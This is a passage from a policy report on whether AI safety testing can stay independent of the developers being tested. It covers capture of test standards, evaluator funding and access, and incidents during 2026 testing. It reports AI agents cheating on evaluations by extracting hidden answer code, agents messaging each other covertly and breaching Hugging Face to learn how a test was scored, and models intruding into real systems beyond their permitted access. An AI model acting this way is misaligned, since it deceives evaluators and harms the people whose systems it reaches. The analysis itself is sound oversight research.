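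Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. Their book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), sets a heavier burden of proof. Someone who alleges capture has to:

1. say what rule would have served the public, clearly enough for others to dispute it;
2. show that the actual rule departs from it in the industry's favour;
3. show that the industry intended this and worked to bring it about.

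Suppose a committee sets the threshold of a hacking test so that every member's current model passes. The members may have been protecting their products, or they may believe that current models aren't dangerous. The committee's minutes would be much better evidence of self-interest than the threshold itself if they showed that a company first asked for a higher threshold the week after its model failed.

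Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule less useful but still good for the public, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule. A safety test skewed by industry influence could therefore still be worth having if the capture is weak.

### Where an interest can enter

The network-attack test described earlier has at least seven points where a conflict of interest could change what it requires. For each, the table lists a choice that could favour a participant and an honest reason for making the same choice.

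| What the committee decides | A choice that could favour a participant | An honest reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Exempt models that a developer uses only internally | Testing every experiment would be slow |
| Dangers covered | Include hacking but leave out manipulation | Evaluators can measure hacking more reliably |
| Measure | Count only completed thefts, so a model that stops one step short scores zero | A completed theft leaves less room for argument |
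| Threshold | Set it just above the members' best models | Customers have used those models for months without disaster |
| Process or result | Require the developer to run and document the test, but not to pass it | Pass marks go out of date quickly |
| Secrecy | Let the developer approve the report | Details could help attackers or expose trade secrets |
| Cost | Repeat the whole test after every minor update | A minor update can add a dangerous ability |

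Most of these choices reduce the burden on developers. The last increases it, though large developers might still want it. At the earlier estimate of up to €160,000 for one network test, a company that released 20 versions a year would pay up to €3.2 million. That is about 0.03% of revenue for a company with sales of €10 billion, and 16% for one with sales of €20 million.

### One model, three scores

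A scoring rule can affect a test's result more than the model's behavior does. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

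| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so the treatment of cheating determines which company's model looks more capable. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

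Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them if the standard used METR's usual method and the central estimate, but would need them under either alternative. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would argue for counting cheating as failure, but might prefer counting it as success when advertising the model.

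Each rule suits a different question. A customer who wants working software has good reason to treat a cheating run as a failure. But in a hacking test, a model that plants exploits to reveal hidden information has shown some of the ability being tested. Excluding cheating runs can also affect the result. It left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can move the estimate a long way. A standard could require evaluators to publish all three figures, along with the rate of cheating.

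There is no sign that OpenAI influenced the scoring, since METR applied its standard method and then published the alternatives. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had accepted the same condition when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

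### Who would gain from a limit on perplexity?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree on the limits and not cross them until they could monitor AI behaviour better, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of *N* tokens,

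log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower figure. Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76.

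Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI calculated the figures on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. If the industry adopted that sample as its standard test, OpenAI would control the test. The test might not favor OpenAI, however. Its models may have learned the company's coding style from similar files, so they could predict the sample unusually well and appear closer to the limit.

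A more important bias is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach it to reason and follow instructions. Pachocki acknowledges, in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity would therefore restrict developers that rely on better pretraining more than those that rely on post-training.

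*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that period would hardly have counted against a perplexity limit. But a limit agreed now could restrain the company, because its base models have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

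Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress could continue under such a limit. Using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts a model's score on a general capability index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. With perplexity held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to closed models, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would, particularly once a limit had pushed developers to concentrate on other methods.

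He also describes a crude way to cheat. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Developers normally want their scores to look good, but a limit of this kind would reward them for making a model look worse than it is.

It is impossible to say whether the proposal favours OpenAI over its rivals while the others keep their perplexity figures secret. A limit just beyond OpenAI's best model would stop OpenAI soon and let slower companies catch up. If a competitor were already past that limit, it would have to stop first. Pachocki accepted a commercial disadvantage by showing competitors where OpenAI stands, which is evidence against a purely selfish motive. But OpenAI also had a reason to look careful, because California had sued it a week earlier, alleging that it developed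 models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable.

The proposal also lacks the details needed to determine whom it would disadvantage. Pachocki named no initial limit or starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that it is unclear what safety milestone would lift the limit and who would verify it.

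### A letter about boilers and a packed meeting

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes boiler codes that many American governments have incorporated into law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer that sold a boiler safety device and had won a customer from a competitor, McDonnell & Miller.

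A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. After he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, the company wrote to ASME asking whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's complied. ASME passed the question to the chairman, who drafted an "unofficial response" that an ASME employee signed. The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers. Hydrolevel asked for a correction but still met resistance after the committee replied.

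The wording of the code had not changed. A body that tests AI will also have to answer questions of interpretation, such as whether a model that copies half of the target file has stolen it. An employee of one developer could then rule on a competitor's model.

The steel industry tried a different method against plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. One of its expert panels had approved a proposal to permit plastic conduit, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting. The largest American producer of steel conduit and its allies packed the meeting with new members recruited only to vote against the proposal, and it failed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).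 A jury had awarded a plastic conduit manufacturer $3.8 million, before the tripling required by American antitrust law, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion in the case.

Both cases come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's burden of proof. The plaintiffs could show what the companies did and why, and the expert panel's approval indicated what the electrical code might have contained without the packed vote. The association's broad membership, with seats for unions, insurers, firefighters and academics, didn't protect it from the packed vote.

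In both cases, a company used a safety standard to keep a competitor's product out, rather than weakening a safety rule for its own. A committee looking only for lax thresholds would miss this kind of abuse. The judgments are about competition and don't settle whether the excluded products were as safe as the established ones.

### What antitrust law allows AI developers to do together

The Supreme Court held ASME liable for the letter even though ASME gained nothing from it. The Court reasoned that a standards body lends its reputation to the people who speak for it and is best placed to stop them from abusing that reputation. If the body were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its committees. Three justices dissented. ASCE (2011), the American civil engineers' society, concludes that engineers can ethically serve on a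 committee despite a personal interest if the committee is balanced, members disclose their interests and everyone acts in good faith.

The steel producers argued that they had merely been lobbying. American antitrust law protects companies that urge a government to restrict trade, and governments routinely adopted the electrical code. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* framed the question as whether excluding a competitor from a private standard counts as petitioning merely because governments later put that standard in their codes. The Supreme Court held that it doesn't count, at least where a company with a financial interest takes part in the decision and the standard itself affects the market. The producers had literally obeyed the association's rules, but that didn't protect them because the rules lacked adequate safeguards against bias.

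An AI developer's legal protection therefore depends on where it argues for a test. OpenAI can ask Congress for a test that its competitors would fail, and the request is generally protected even if its motive is commercial. If OpenAI secured the same test through SAFA, and large customers then refused to buy from anyone who failed, that protection would not cover the resulting harm to competitors. A competitor would still have to prove that the restriction was unreasonable.

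SAFA itself could also be liable for what a founder's employee did in its name. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduces this risk by sparing a standards body triple damages if it notifies the authorities of its work. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it covers only bodies that meet criteria such as openness and a balance of interests, which a group run by three competitors might struggle to show.

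Agreeing to release fewer models limits what customers can buy, so it is much harder to defend than publishing a common test method. Dario Amodei has asked for an antitrust exemption so that American laboratories can coordinate on safety. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* objects that companies left out of the discussions would be subject to limits they had no say in. An exemption would make it easier for rivals to share warnings or slow down together, but depending on its wording, it could also prevent a company in Hydrolevel's position from suing.

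### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. The site doesn't test for danger, but journalists and companies have treated its ranking as an important measure of progress, which gives developers a commercial reason to do well on it.

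*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the operators had let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. The highest score would, on average, be about two standard errors too high, or about 20 points if the standard error were 10. New votes after release can correct this if the developer releases the same version. But a developer can also use private testing to find the version that best suits Arena voters' tastes, and votes after release won't remove that advantage.

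The same practice would be more worrying in a hacking test. The model in the earlier example succeeds in 5% of attempts, so it has only an 8% chance of failing all fifty and appearing safe. If its developer could run the full test 27 times and publish only the best result, the model would have an 88% chance of appearing safe. Singh and colleagues recommend that the operators publish every score, with no option to withdraw one.

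Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of the Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. This matters because developers can train on the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They didn't measure the gain on the live site.

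The site's operators disputed the findings, arguing that every developer was free to submit more models, so one company's heavier testing wasn't unfair to another. They also put the share of open models at about 40%. Singh and colleagues report a similar figure, 38.6%, when they combine open-weight and fully open-source models, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

The critics have an interest too, since several work for Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models and thought the site showed them to voters too rarely. They disclose this, and some of their co-authors are at universities. The critics don't accuse the operators of deliberately favouring large companies, and they allow that the problems may have built up through successive concessions to those companies. The study is strong evidence that some companies had an advantage and used it, but it doesn't show that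 they asked for it.

### The drafts of the European code of practice

The European code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to danger testing. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Their first draft, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. Developers still had to assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

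The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had been invited to separate workshops with the people leading the drafting, while other participants had fewer opportunities to press their case. The change reduced developers' work and followed heavy lobbying, but it also had a legal rationale. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler model can discriminate against job applicants. It isn't possible to tell from the drafts alone whether the lobbying or the legal rationale led to the change. The final code, published in July 2025, still required outside evaluation of many models, and Meta refused to sign it.

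### Documented, plausible and contrary cases

Chatbot Arena provides a documented case of selective score publication in AI, and METR's reports show that a developer can have the right to approve what an evaluator publishes. METR's three figures show that a scoring rule can reverse a result, but nobody has shown that a company chose one for that purpose. The list of dangers that must be covered got shorter in the European drafts, but the drafts don't show why. It is plausible, but not documented, that companies have set thresholds to suit their own models or made tests expensive to exclude rivals. Few danger tests have a pass mark, so there has been little opportunity to observe either.

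Developers have also asked for stricter rules than they face, which Stigler's theory can explain if the rules hurt their competitors more. In July 2026 Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central's *Cui Bono* argues that these proposals matched Anthropic's commercial position, although the tests would apply to Anthropic too. The opponents of restrictions also had interests. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, helped lead a letter, signed by more than 270 companies, against "premature restrictions" on those models.

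The dispute over open models shows how hard it is to separate safety concerns from commercial advantage. Xataka argues that only closed developers could obtain the safety certificates that Amodei wants, because developers of open models can't control the copies people download. But people can easily remove the safeguards from those copies, which is a real danger, so a committee with no commercial interests might adopt the same rule.

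Some proposals would burden large closed developers more. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz cites the argument that in practice it would impose no restrictions on open models and expensive ones on closed laboratories, though he had not yet analysed the bill in detail. Critics still accused the bill's sponsors of trying to kill open source.

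A company's request for a strict test is more convincing if the test could delay its own next model, and would be even more convincing if the company kept supporting the test after failing it.

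## Can testers be independent of the companies that pay them?

A sound test can still give a misleading result if the evaluator depends on the company it is judging. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and whether to invite it back, and may review the report before publication. Payment is only one source of dependence, and the best-known evaluator, METR, takes no fees from developers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. By the end of November, Anthropic had given METR most of that access, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four evaluators.

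### Who funds the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations. It says its supporters include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers but accepts free use of the companies' models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) reported that its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million.

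Donations don't remove every conflict of interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's founder, Barnes, has written that the organisation is "not immune from conflicting incentives". METR also competes with the developers for staff, so some of its researchers could later work for a company they have evaluated.

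METR also needs developers' cooperation to do most of its work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. If a developer withdrew its cooperation, METR would lose no fees, but it would lose access to the models its donors most want it to examine.

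CNBC reports that most specialist evaluators are small non-profits. The field includes Apollo Research and Transluce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it examines employ thousands. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator has to worry about whether its business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

A large firm depends less on any one client, but it may have more to sell. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Even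 if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive without the contract, but the Faculty staff who do the work might depend on it more.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. AFP reports that they wanted evaluators not to belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt Anthropic's models. The condition on payment also leaves a gap, because a developer that pays a fixed fee can still decide whether to renew the contract based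 on the findings.

### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

Evaluators have much more access than they did in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the organisation's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, which it ran under non-disclosure agreements and with no right to share its findings with outsiders. For a report in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* notes that the companies had an approval step for non-public evidence. METR still published the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

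Publication was harder to agree on than access. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers:

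| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can criticise publicly |
| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a developer they assess.

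Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's work inside the company to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic because the company invited it.

In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing an alarming estimate, but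 outsiders couldn't check an important part of the reasoning behind it.

### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the Accord. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on ITPro's account.

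| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | One training run at first; a second, broader assessment still under negotiation |
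| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives the most detail about what a tester can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence weakens its report. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

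OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can consult only researchers OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support its complaint that testers get much less access than employees do. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

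The agreements do offer more time than OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Those three researchers spent six days on site, or 18 person-days, while Apollo's six people will have around 500. The three researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They were unpaid and published embarrassing findings, so the main weakness of their investigation was a lack of time rather than of independence.

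Some limits on testers' access are reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Outside testers can also cause harm by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test, run by the company Irregular, gave models access to the public internet. These risks justify secure computers and a closed list of trade secrets, but they are a weaker reason to let an AI company choose which of its employees an evaluator may interview.

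### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's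 commitment to safety* (2026). The three fired employees published a letter on 8 October urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company denies the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz) reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or the breach.

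The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The two accounts could overlap, because a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing what he considered his job. OpenAI may also have details that it can't publish without exposing the same information again. Either way, the dismissals could make evaluation harder, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, though the fear would be understandable.

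A clear rule about what employees may tell testers would reduce the problem. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for listed categories that they can check before speaking. If OpenAI selects all of Apollo's contacts at the company, Apollo is less likely to hear from an employee who thinks a safeguard has failed but is afraid to say so.

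### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

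The economists and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, they made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual market price.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
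- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Results under the old system were largely made up. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

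The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that puts different pollutants on a common scale, and the largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and supervised all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

### What carries over to AI

A central fund would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers could pay into the fund, which would hire the evaluators, so no company would directly pay the evaluator that judged it. But this would solve only part of the problem, because it wouldn't guarantee evaluators access to the systems they test.

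Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were hundreds of plants and many auditors able to do the same job. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their evaluators have different specialties, such as biology at SecureBio and the internal workings of models at Goodfire. A fund, rather than the developer, could still choose the evaluator for each company without a lottery. The developer would then need a way to object to an evaluator with poor security, but could also use it to object to one it merely found too strict.

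A deeper problem for back-checking is that AI testing has no agreed measurement. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with an accepted method. A second AI evaluator has the advantage of testing an exact copy of the model, but may still get a different result by using a different method. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 because of how METR treated cheating. If a second evaluator had reported the highest figure and METR only the lowest, the gap would not have shown that either was dishonest.

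Even if evaluators agreed on a method, their results would sometimes differ by chance. The model in the earlier network test steals the target file in 5% of attempts. If two honest evaluators each made ten attempts, there would be a 48% chance that one saw at least one success and the other saw none. A back-check that treated every such disagreement as misconduct would punish honest evaluators. Making more attempts would help, as would comparing estimated success rates with their margins of error.

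Even without an agreed measure of danger, a second evaluator could confirm from the logs that the first made the promised number of attempts, used the stated prompts and reported every result. Random sampling would be less useful than in Gujarat because there would be so few assessments. If engineers back-check 20% of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. An evaluator who completes only three assessments a year, and falsifies all of them, would have a 49% chance, so it would make more sense to check every assessment.

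The Gujarat reforms also had legal force, since plants had to submit to an audit and the regulator could punish those that exceeded a fixed limit. An honest AI evaluation has no comparable effect when the developer can refuse access or when no rule sets the result a model must reach. Mondaq notes that the Accord doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Better incentives for evaluators could therefore make reports more truthful without making any model safer.

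### Licensing and registering the evaluators

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CNBC, Fathom, a policy non-profit, introduced the idea of verification organisations in June 2025. Under Fathom's plan, the government would license private groups to test whether AI companies met safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" their work.

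A government can revoke a dishonest evaluator's licence, but it has no such power under a private contract or the Accord. SAFA's planned certificates would work similarly, but three developers would be setting up the body that issues them. A register is weaker. It lets the public see who the auditors are and can make misconduct easier to trace, but by itself it doesn't change who chooses or pays them.

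Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on licences alone. The state regulator had approved the auditors who reported that dirty plants were clean. Fathom describes its plan as a marketplace, and in a marketplace the customer normally chooses the supplier. If developers could choose among licensed evaluators, each evaluator would still have a reason to please them, unless the regulator checked evaluators' work and withdrew licences when it found false reports.

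Anthropic supported both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. The companies may want outside scrutiny, or they may prefer private evaluators to a government agency that tests models itself. OpenAI has also told a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act that it supports the bill's provision for independent verification organisations. Fathom helped draft the bill, so it too has a stake in the plan's success. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards the same kind of system, so a developer could have to deal with several states' lists of approved evaluators.

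## Did testing standards exist before the serious incidents of 2026?

Developers had testing guidance before the incidents of 2026, but most of it covered measuring models' capabilities rather than containing them during tests. Older computer-security guidance covered isolation and monitoring but was generally voluntary for private companies. Most of the breaches happened while developers were testing or training models, so the testing itself caused harm. A simple network check would probably have prevented the breaches in Anthropic's tests, but it is much less clear that a written standard would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

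### What happened, and how long it took to come out

The earliest known breaches date from April. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests, hosted exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left it on. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a company database holding several hundred rows of data.

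Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this cautiously encouraging, but six runs across three different exercises can't show that newer models are safer.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The agent had been collecting data on public health. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed three government websites, while UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, citing The Guardian, reports that it accessed the agency Services Australia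 and three other systems.

The attack on Hugging Face followed on 11–13 July. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a test called ExploitGym, and had switched off the safeguards that apply when customers use the models. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. They gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

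Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
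| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

Government testers had an incident too. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

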